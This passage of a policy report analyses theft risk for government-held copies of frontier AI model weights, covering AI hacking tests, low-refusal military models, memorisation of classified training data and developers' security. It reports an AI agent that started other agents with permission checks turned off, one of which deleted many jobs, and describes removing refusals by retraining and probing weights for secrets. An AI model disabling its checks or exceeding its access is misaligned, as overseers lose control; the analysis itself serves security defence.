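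- In July, intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials at a company that hosts open models, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.
- In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about Chinese efforts to copy US models. As Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the warning was about distillation, not stolen weights.
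- In October, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes the alleged aim as capturing confidential talk about the company's technology.

The Mythos case is the most relevant to government copies because the weak point was again an outside organisation. The people who gained access could only use the model, but if the vendor had held the weights, it might have lost those too. If the charge against the engineer is true, someone inside a leading developer was willing to spy on it.

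The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Suppose five leading developers have each had weights worth stealing for three years, which makes 15 developer-years without a confirmed theft. Even if every theft came to light, that record would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of up to about 18% per developer. Thefts often don't come to light, so the true risk could be higher. Government copies have existed only since about 2024 and at few known sites, so their clean record is even weaker evidence of safety.

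### AI models as attackers

Estimates based on losses between 2008 and 2017 assume human attackers, but AI models now do much of an attacker's work at far lower cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The institute had spent five months building and hardening the network, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike in earlier tests, it had not planted a way in.

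In a UK cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the testing institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

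Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies', so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute describes the result as a minimum and believes the models can do more.

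Models are improving quickly. Only in April did Claude Mythos Preview become the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in just three of ten attempts. But models still have limits on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested that model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. Stealing weights from a well-defended site might require solving a problem at the "Elite" level.

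Thieves won't always need a leading company's model either. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current lag holds, anyone could run a model with Astra's hacking skills and no safeguards during 2027. The institute cautions that it can't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

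*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, helped by cheap open models. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation.

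These results support the IFP's warning that AI will empower attackers with few resources. A criminal group with $1 million could pay for thousands of runs at $168 each. It would still have to get into the network, avoid the defenders and move a terabyte of data out, none of which the test covered.

An air gap reduces the advantage that frontier models give attackers but does not remove it. An attacker on the internet can direct a frontier model against a developer's connected systems from anywhere. Inside an isolated network, the attacker would have to bring a model in, and a laptop could run only a smaller, less capable one. But some classified networks now provide a frontier model to their own staff. A dishonest employee there would already have access to one, so the host's monitoring of prompts would matter more.

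Cheaper attacks probably raise the risk to the core weights faster than the risk to an isolated copy, so by the earlier arithmetic a well-guarded government copy would account for a smaller share of the total risk. The 1% guess for a classified site should still rise somewhat, because each new version of the model and much of the software the site installs start on the developer's connected systems.

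## What a thief would gain from a government version

A government version is a developer's ordinary model, adjusted for agencies. Someone who steals it gets most of what the developer sells to the public, plus whatever the adjustment added. An old version might be worth less than the current commercial model, but one that the Pentagon had trained on secret documents could be worth far more.

### Ability

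Developers usually adjust a model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by fine-tuning Meta's open Llama model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and guides from the intelligence agencies. All of its ability in programming and chemistry comes from Llama. Fine-tuning sometimes damages older skills, but the hosts of Claude Gov compare each new version with baselines and would probably notice a large loss. A thief could therefore use a government version in place of the commercial model of the same generation and lose very little.

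The capabilities added to a government version are worth less to a foreign state than they seem. Anthropic lists better command of languages "critical to national security operations". These presumably include the languages of American rivals, whose intelligence services need the least help with them. But Anthropic also lists better interpretation of cybersecurity data, which any intelligence service could use.

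A foreign state might want a particular model simply because a US agency relies on it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA has used Mythos experimentally to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If China had the same weights, it could run the same search on its own networks and fix what it found. It could also write false intelligence reports and privately test which ones the model accepted as genuine. This advantage would last as long as the agency kept using that model, even after better ones were free to download. But if the agency's version is close to the commercial one, weights stolen from the developer would be nearly as useful.

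### Refusals

Anthropic makes a narrow claim about refusals, that the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and says they passed the same safety testing as its other models. It makes sense for a commercial model to refuse a document marked Top Secret, since someone who pastes one into a public website is probably leaking it. But an analyst working with one in a classified facility is doing an ordinary job. Anthropic could remove such refusals and still have the model refuse to help with a nerve agent.

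The Pentagon seems to have wanted something broader from OpenAI. In February 2026 it was pressing AI companies to put their tools on classified networks with fewer user restrictions, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Biddle describes a contract document, "P00003", that the Pentagon released to The Intercept in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", and OpenAI's listed tasks include testing and refining them.

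OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this phrase is not in the contract they signed. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an early draft and that the company had rejected the wording. The evidence for this is mixed:

- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing the Pentagon released was marked as a draft.
- A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003.
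- A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the executed contract, told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation, and eventually said it was not the final version.
- The contract update of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

Both denials are about the wording and leave open how often the models OpenAI supplies to the military refuse requests. OpenAI could supply a model that rarely refuses even without such a clause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

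The theft of such a model would matter less than it sounds, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. This would cost more for a frontier model than for the small models in published experiments, but a state capable of such a theft could easily afford it. A thief who wanted an unrestricted model might do better to target the developer's own systems, which may hold versions that refuse even less because they have not yet had safety training.

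A thief would still gain somewhat more from a low-refusal government version than from the standard model. Retraining a model normally takes more memory than running it, so a criminal group might be able to run a stolen frontier model but not alter it. Crude retraining can also damage the model, whereas the developer has tested its own low-refusal version. Retraining a model to remove refusals does not supply knowledge that the developer deliberately left out of the training data. If a developer put such material back for a government customer, a thief would gain something hard to reproduce. Anthropic's published list of changes to Claude Gov does not include any such addition.

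Refusal rates matter much more when an intruder can send prompts but cannot take the weights, as with the outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos in April. Someone with a stolen login to a low-refusal model would get help that the commercial model refuses, without retraining anything.

### Secrets in the weights

As far as anyone has disclosed, the government versions that companies have described contain no secrets. However, Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a 2026 report in MIT Technology Review that the department plans to train copies of AI models on classified data, in a data centre approved for classified projects. Such models might give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that have no public record. The report is not evidence that any such model exists yet.

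Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of text, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in similar text. It doesn't store the documents themselves, but as Feldman notes, researchers have found models repeating passages of their training data, particularly those that appeared often or contained unusual sequences. Intelligence files have plenty of both. An agent's code name may recur in hundreds of reports, and a set of coordinates is unlike most other text in the data.

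A thief with the weights can search for such passages more thoroughly than an ordinary user, who sees only the model's answers. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. To test a guess, the thief could enter the start of a sentence about a secret source and compare the probabilities for 20 candidate names. A thief who also had the commercial version could compare the two models to tell which information came from the classified files and which came from the internet. The results would be uncertain, because models also give high probabilities to falsehoods, but a foreign intelligence service could check them against what it already knew.

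Feldman argues that known safeguards make this risk increasingly manageable, but several of them would not protect a stolen copy. The host's machines run the filters that block sensitive answers and keep the logs of what the model has disclosed, so a thief who copies the weights leaves both behind. Testers can look for memorised passages before anyone uses the model, but this helps only with the passages they find. Differential privacy is more robust because it adds random noise during training, so its effect is in the weights.

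In its strictest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one document changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so the weights reveal very little about any single document. But for a fact that appears in 100 documents, the limit rises to e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is too weak to be useful. Many of the facts an agency most wants to protect, such as the identity of a long-serving source, may appear in many documents. More noise would help, but it would also reduce the model's accuracy, which is the reason for training on secrets.

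Agencies can avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and having the model look up documents in a database when it answers a question. A thief would then have to steal the database as well as the weights to get the documents, though both might be in the same building.

US intelligence rules may also discourage training on secrets. Interim guidance from November 2024 requires an intelligence agency that fine-tunes a model on covered data, such as information about Americans, to follow the same retention and search rules it applies to databases. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for weights, and that cautious agencies will avoid training models themselves as a result.

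If the Pentagon goes ahead with training on classified documents, it will presumably classify the weights as highly as the documents. Anthropic probably keeps a copy of Claude Gov on its ordinary servers, but the developer of a classified model could not, so a thief would have to get into a classified site. The weights would attract spies who want military secrets as well as those who want a frontier model, which gives a foreign intelligence service more reason to use one of its limited operations on that site.

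The government may also create more copies of such a file. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to share customised AI where possible and to start exchanging models across separate secure networks within 120 days. Every network that received a model trained on secrets would also receive whatever the model had memorised, and some users there might lack permission to read the original documents.

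### Age

A stolen model is worth much less once free models catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes less than a year, and the AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber ability. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also says the gap had "narrowed sharply" by June 2026, although closed models were still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit software flaws.

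Government copies are often some way behind the frontier. GPT-4 had been public for 14 months when news of the intelligence agencies' copy came out in May 2024. The o3 weights reached Los Alamos only weeks after o3's public release, but if the laboratory still uses them, it is running a model that is more than a year and a half old and that free models have overtaken. Approval takes time even for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil after "months of security testing".

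Suppose approval takes three months and the host installs a new model every six months. Each copy is three months old when it arrives and nine months old when the next one replaces it. If open models are seven months behind the frontier, a stolen copy is better than a free download only during the first four of those six months. If they are four months behind, the advantage lasts only for the first month. If they are nearly a year behind, the copy stays ahead for all six months.

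Secrets in the weights would keep their value much longer. The name of an agent can remain dangerous to reveal for decades.

The White House wants to shorten the delay. The June memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and to update their purchasing rules to close the "capability gap" between the public and national security staff. Small Wars Journal describes that phrase as a tacit admission that classification and procurement have left military users behind. Vincent reported in September that Emil Michael had argued for having several suppliers out of the same concern, since a single one might not have "kept up with the frontier". By then, users of the Maven military data platform had newer versions of ChatGPT. Shortening the delay would also make a stolen government copy more valuable, because the model would be more current.

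Government staff may complain about their AI tools even when the models are current. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the surrounding software, which did not let GenAI.mil users build agents or connect the models to their email. A thief could add those tools to a stolen model and might get more out of it than government staff do.

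### Early access under the 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, could give the government access to much newer models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Developers may choose to give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on their hacking ability. The order rules out a compulsory licence and does not contain the words "weights" or "copy".

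NSA "access" to a model is ambiguous. Defense One notes that the agency could use a model through a service the company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive access to test the security of classified networks. Running a version on an isolated government network would require a new copy.

The detailed terms might settle the question, but the White House did not publish them when it finalised them in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

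Past practice suggests that government testers get remote access to models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the Commerce Department's AI testing office that promised "access to major new models", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The office, now called CAISI, has since completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

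Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic suspended the model because of the export-control order, Defense One reported. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot shut down Claude on a defence network, so those parts of the agency were most likely using a service outside such a network, run by Anthropic or a cloud provider. Other parts may still have had a copy.

The main reason to expect copies is that the order calls for a classified testing process. If the test questions are secret, an agency can't send them to a company's ordinary servers. It would have to bring the weights onto a classified machine or use a cleared facility that already held them. It could avoid both by sending unclassified questions and keeping only the scoring and the threshold secret.

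The public record suggests that the government has access to models, but doesn't confirm that any developer has handed over a copy under the order. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but didn't say whether any company had provided an unreleased one. The government has more reason to want a copy once the military starts to depend on a model. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military needs for its missions, and keeping a copy on a government network is the obvious way to do that.

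A copy delivered for early testing would be an unusually good target. The 30-day testing period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be long before the public can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies in April and launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, in June. On a similar schedule, a thief who stole a government copy at the start of testing would have the model about three months before the public.

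Even remote testing produces information worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the programme could concentrate sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems. A foreign state could use a list of the attacks a new model can carry out, or of the ways around its safeguards, even without the weights.

### Unreleased models

The best models are usually available only inside the company that developed them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from the first half of 2025, argues that these internal models are more valuable to China than released ones. They include future products still in testing and specialised models for AI research. China could use a stolen research model to build its own next generation of AI, a more lasting gain than one finished product.

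The article also predicts that China would distil stolen models into smaller ones that need fewer chips. That partly answers the objection that export controls on chips would stop China from making full use of a frontier model. But automated research takes a lot of computing power for experiments as well as for running the model, so a shortage of chips would still slow China down.

A thief who copies weights from a classified cloud gets only the finished model, while a thief inside the developer's network could also take the research methods behind it, which RAND treats as a separate asset.

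| Stolen file | Ability | Government secrets in the weights | Where a thief could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current commercial model | The best on public sale | None | The developer and its cloud providers |
| Government version such as Claude Gov | Close to its commercial counterpart, which may be an older model | None disclosed | A classified site, and probably the developer |
| Version trained on classified data (planned) | Similar to the model it started from | Possibly names, places and methods | Classified sites only (inferred) |
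| Unreleased internal model | Often higher than anything on sale | None | The developer, and a government site only if early access includes a copy |

A state that only wants the most capable model should therefore target the developer first. The developer has the better model, and security reviews put the leading developers at or below SL3. An ordinary government version is worth stealing mainly if its host guards it badly. This order changes if the government has a copy of an unreleased model or trains a model on secrets that the developer doesn't hold.

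## Whether government work strengthens the developer's own security

The argument that government work makes a developer's weights safer has four steps:

1. Government customers demand better security than commercial ones do.
2. The developer meets their demands.
3. The demands cover the systems that hold the core weights, or the improvements spread to those systems.
4. The core weights become safer by more than the government copies add in risk.

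The record shows fairly clearly that agencies ask for more security and developers comply. It is much harder to show that any of this added security protects the core weights. Nearly all the evidence concerns Anthropic, because its government work ended up in court and it publishes regular security reports.

### What the government inspected

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, authorised Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work. Few commercial customers ask for anything comparable. The approvals are good evidence that Anthropic or its hosts met the requirements at the time.

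A facility clearance makes a company eligible to handle classified information. The government checks who owns and controls the company, paying particular attention to foreign investors, and vets its senior managers. The company must appoint a security officer, train its cleared staff and run a programme to detect insider threats among them. These rules exist to protect classified information. The commercial Claude weights aren't classified, so the rules don't apply to the data centres that hold them. A company can have a clearance without keeping classified information on its premises, if its staff do their classified work at government sites.

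For FedRAMP High, an assessor tests one defined system against a list of about 400 security controls. The company draws an "authorisation boundary" around the machines and services that handle an agency's data, plus anything their security depends on. A training cluster has no agency data on it, so it normally falls outside the boundary. Each machine inside requires more documents, tests and regular scans, so the company has a reason to keep the boundary small. IL4 and IL5 build on the FedRAMP controls, adding rules about separating military data from other customers' data and about who may administer the system.

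| Approval | What inspectors examine | Are training clusters and research storage inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret facility clearance | Ownership, senior managers, cleared staff and the handling of classified information | No, unless they hold classified information |
| FedRAMP High | The cloud system that handles agencies' unclassified data | Probably not (inferred); the boundary is unpublished |
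| IL4 and IL5 | The same kind of system, with extra rules on separation and administrators | Probably not (inferred); the boundary is unpublished |

Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the boundaries for Claude. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners' platforms, so the boundary probably surrounds a cloud provider's service. If so, the assessors spent most of their time examining the provider's machines rather than Anthropic's.

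Systems that serve both the authorised service and the research storage are an exception. If Anthropic's engineers used one login system to reach both, an assessor would have to examine it, and any improvement to it would also protect the core weights. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic shares systems in this way.

The government could have used its purchasing power to demand stronger protection for the core weights, but there is no public sign that it did. When Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from defence work at a February 2026 meeting, he did not say that its models were insecure. Anthropic risked losing a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to keep its two limits on military use, so it might also have refused an expensive demand to rebuild its training clusters.

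### Protecting the customer's data and protecting the weights

In an online discussion of Anthropic's security policy, one commenter asked how a company that did not claim to stop state-backed hackers could process classified information. They reasoned that a server safe enough for secrets must be safe enough for weights. Someone replied that the Top Secret deployment was probably reasonably secure, but that the weights were also stored in many data centres connected to the internet. Anthropic could remove them from those data centres only by closing its consumer service and losing nearly all its income.

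The reply is essentially right. Guarding classified systems protects an agency's secret documents because the documents should exist only there. A model's weights exist wherever the model runs and wherever its developer trains it, so a strong defence at one site protects only the copy there. A thief who can't reach Claude Gov could steal the similar commercial model instead.

Many defences, including guards, encryption and careful administration, protect both model weights and intelligence reports, but some protect only one of the two, contrary to the commenter's assumption that the same defences work for both. Anthropic's published list of controls for its weights begins with limits on how fast data can leave a sensitive system. Such limits can delay the theft of a terabyte of weights by days, but a short intelligence report can still get out in seconds. Rules about which analyst may read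 which report don't protect the weights, because no analyst needs the weights file.

Protecting the agencies' data can make the model weights harder to guard. Denying Anthropic access to Claude Gov keeps the agencies' prompts private, but it also prevents the company from looking for signs of theft.

### What can carry over

Most of what protects a classified site stays there, because the air gap, guards, cleared administrators and monitoring belong to the host. Anthropic stated in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Gov runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. As a host, Amazon has gained much of the practical experience of running Claude in isolation. It also hosts commercial Claude models and could apply some of that experience to them.

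Staff can carry security habits from government work into the developer's other work. An engineer who has prepared a model for a classified network has learned to document every change and to expect an inspector to check it, and may work on the commercial models the following month. Nobody has published any measure of how much this helps.

A company that must watch for warning signs of insider threats among its cleared staff could also extend that programme to everyone with access to the weights. It would have less information about uncleared staff, because the government's background checks cover only people who apply for clearances. US clearances normally require citizenship, and in *Security* Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said that an extremely high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Many of the people closest to the core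 weights may therefore be outside the system that vets the government team.

Warnings about specific threats are probably the most valuable thing a clearance brings. An intelligence officer can tell a cleared employee which foreign service is trying to get into the company and how. The employee may not be free to repeat this to uncleared colleagues and may have to ask them to change a system without saying why, but the change would still help protect the core weights. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, argues that defenders need such information fast enough to fix weaknesses before attackers use them. It proposes a federal hub to share the information among intelligence agencies, government AI testers and agencies that defend against attacks. A government could also give these warnings to developers that don't sell to it.

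Security designs for government hosting are hard to reuse in a developer's own work. In May 2026, when Claude had been running on isolated government networks for some time, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible for its own work within one to two years. It had set out to study the idea as one of its "moonshot" security projects. A government host runs a finished model and replaces it occasionally, while researchers change code, bring in data and start new experiments all day, and isolation slows each of those steps.

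By October the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and measured some of the resulting loss in productivity, though it had not done much work on physical security to match. It also planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. Experience with Claude Gov would help most with that move, but the roadmap doesn't mention government work as a source of the design.

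### What Anthropic says about its own hardening

Anthropic's largest known effort to protect its core weights began in early April 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company put the single goal of hardening its defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

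Several of the results are directly relevant to weight theft. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also required internal services to verify each other's identities and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's staff were using AI agents on a scale that older controls could not handle, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. It did not mention government customers. The work also began about five weeks after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so pressure from the Pentagon as a buyer is an unlikely explanation. A classified warning, which Anthropic could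 not have published, might have played a part, but the company had sufficient reasons without one.

Anthropic's earlier plans are more ambiguous evidence. In October 2024, the company set out the protections it intended for its more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). These included an insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person for access to weights, and fake weights to bait intruders. It also planned to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, a standard practice in government counterintelligence. US intelligence and defence agencies were already using Claude that year, so they may have influenced the plan, but Anthropic presented it as a requirement of its own safety policy.

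The standards Anthropic names are also commercial ones. Its February report says its weight-security programme broadly follows SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which companies use to reassure business customers about their security and management of AI. The list does not include the federal standards behind FedRAMP or the rules for cleared contractors.

In May 2025, two months after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers its main security standard was meant to stop, which is the opposite of what the hardening claim predicts. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it was most worried about was more likely to come from large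 numbers of people getting past the safeguards. The company's security practices may not have changed, but while it held government work it promised less protection against insiders, the threat a clearance programme is meant to catch.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also had gaps long after the classified work began. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the company's second Risk Report, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake, but could not confirm this because it had no monitoring record. US rules require operators of classified systems to monitor what users do. Anthropic has since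 added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits US and UK government testers with work that "materially improved the security of our systems". This is the closest thing to a direct statement that government work strengthens a developer's own security. But the testers are not customers, and they were looking for ways around safeguards against misuse, which do nothing to prevent weight theft.

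Anthropic's overall security is not encouraging either. After about two years of defence and intelligence use, its February report still placed three groups outside its protections: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept states and sophisticated insiders out of scope and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Security reviews reported in December put the company at or below SL3. Its level might have been even lower without government work, but there is no public evidence of that.

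### What Anthropic's policy requires of copies elsewhere

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has no rule specifically about weights on a partner's systems. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A contract for a government copy would presumably go through this review, but the policy doesn't list what the officer should look for.

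Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, explicitly required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. A complete rewrite that month removed the detailed lists of required controls. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, so the old requirement may still apply in practice.

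Some of those protections, as Anthropic describes them, can't apply to Claude Gov in a classified Amazon cloud, where Amazon's staff run the machines and Anthropic has no access. Anthropic allows only devices it manages to log in to systems containing weights, requires a second Anthropic employee to approve access, and uses technical controls to stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Amazon probably has equivalents for most of these controls, and some may be stricter, but neither company has published a comparison.

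It is also unclear which of the host's staff count as threats. In an informal online comment, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company's protections were meant to cover people at partner organisations who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. By that reading, Amazon administrators with authorised access would count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. The clearance process for Amazon's staff addresses this group, so a government copy may be better protected against these insiders than the commercial copies are.

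The policy's reporting requirement also has a gap. Anthropic must assess publicly deployed models and certain powerful internal ones every three to six months, but Claude Gov doesn't clearly fit either category. The February report did cover Claude Gov, including an evaluation of the version based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the policy seems to leave such coverage to the company's discretion.

In the policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security against foreign states "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level by itself. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic thinks its models could automate research as soon as early 2027, so they may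 pass the threshold for SL4 before its security reaches that level.

These documents are an imperfect guide to practice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Anthropic may therefore attend to partners' systems even though its policy has no rule about them, but outsiders have no commitment against which to check its practice.

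### Rules that could reach the core weights

A government that wants safer core weights could demand them directly. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that four things had to work together: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. Where one was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

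FedRAMP and the clearance system have all four for the systems they cover. Neither sets requirements for the core weights, so inspectors have no standard to check them against and no violations to penalize.

The study then set out four options for AI developers and judged each by how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how much it would burden industry.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
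|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

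The ratings are judgements about outline proposals. Of these, authorisation for federal use comes closest to the claim that government work hardens a developer's security. It would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Outside assessors would check their security, and developers that fell short could lose federal business. Mitch and colleagues rate it "Medium" partly because developers could stay away if the demands were too strict, as Anthropic's willingness to lose its Pentagon work suggests. The requirements would also depend on the sensitivity of the agency's data and the impact of a failure. A developer whose best model only drafted public leaflets for an agency might face light requirements, though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

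Of the three options with binding rules, only government-enforced standards are explicitly meant to stop theft by foreign states. The standards would apply even to developers that sold nothing to the government. Even the weakest option includes some of the benefits that supporters of government work hope for, such as shared intelligence, simulated attacks by government testers, and access to government vetting of staff. None of these benefits requires the government to have a copy of the weights.

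Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for going further. He compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and argues that they can't be expected to hold off foreign intelligence services by themselves. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centres, staff with clearances and continuous security training, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He wants the government to share the cost. Classification would close the gap in the clearance rules by giving the developer a legal duty to protect the core weights.

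The main objections are cost and speed. Mitch and colleagues expect strict rules for every high-risk developer to impose the heaviest burden on industry. Thiergart argues that clearances take too long and that dividing researchers into sealed compartments would slow their work too much.

### How much hardening would be enough

If government work did improve the security of the core weights, even a modest improvement could outweigh the risk added by a few well-guarded copies. Suppose that Claude Gov sits at two classified sites, each with the 1% annual risk guessed earlier for a well-run site, and that the core risk starts at 20%. The core risk would have to fall only to 18.4% to offset the added risk, compared with 11.5% in the example with five copies at 2% each. Removing permanent access for a few dozen accounts might achieve the smaller reduction.

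But improvements support the hardening claim only if they would not have happened without the government work. The April programme probably reduced the core risk by more than 1.6 percentage points, but Anthropic seems to have had enough reason to carry it out without any government customers. For the claim to hold, some of the improvement has to come from the clearance, the authorisations or the intelligence that came with them. The most likely source is classified threat warnings, which are also the one source the public can't check.

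Government approvals also take up the time of security staff, who are scarce. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its moonshot projects by four and a half months so the same people could work on its broader hardening. An engineer who spends months documenting a government cloud region has less time to secure the training clusters. If none of that work can be reused, the core weights could end up slightly less safe than they would have been without the contract.

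## Ways to protect weights held on government systems

A government copy is easiest to steal when the host's staff can read the weights file. Ordinary encryption protects the file on a drive or in transit, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator can then copy them from memory. Methods that compute on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. Confidential computing instead keeps the decrypted weights in a part of the machine that the administrator can't read.

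### How confidential computing works

The developer arranges for the decryption key to go to one approved program on approved hardware, and never to the host's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a general design, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence for a model on a customer's own machines:

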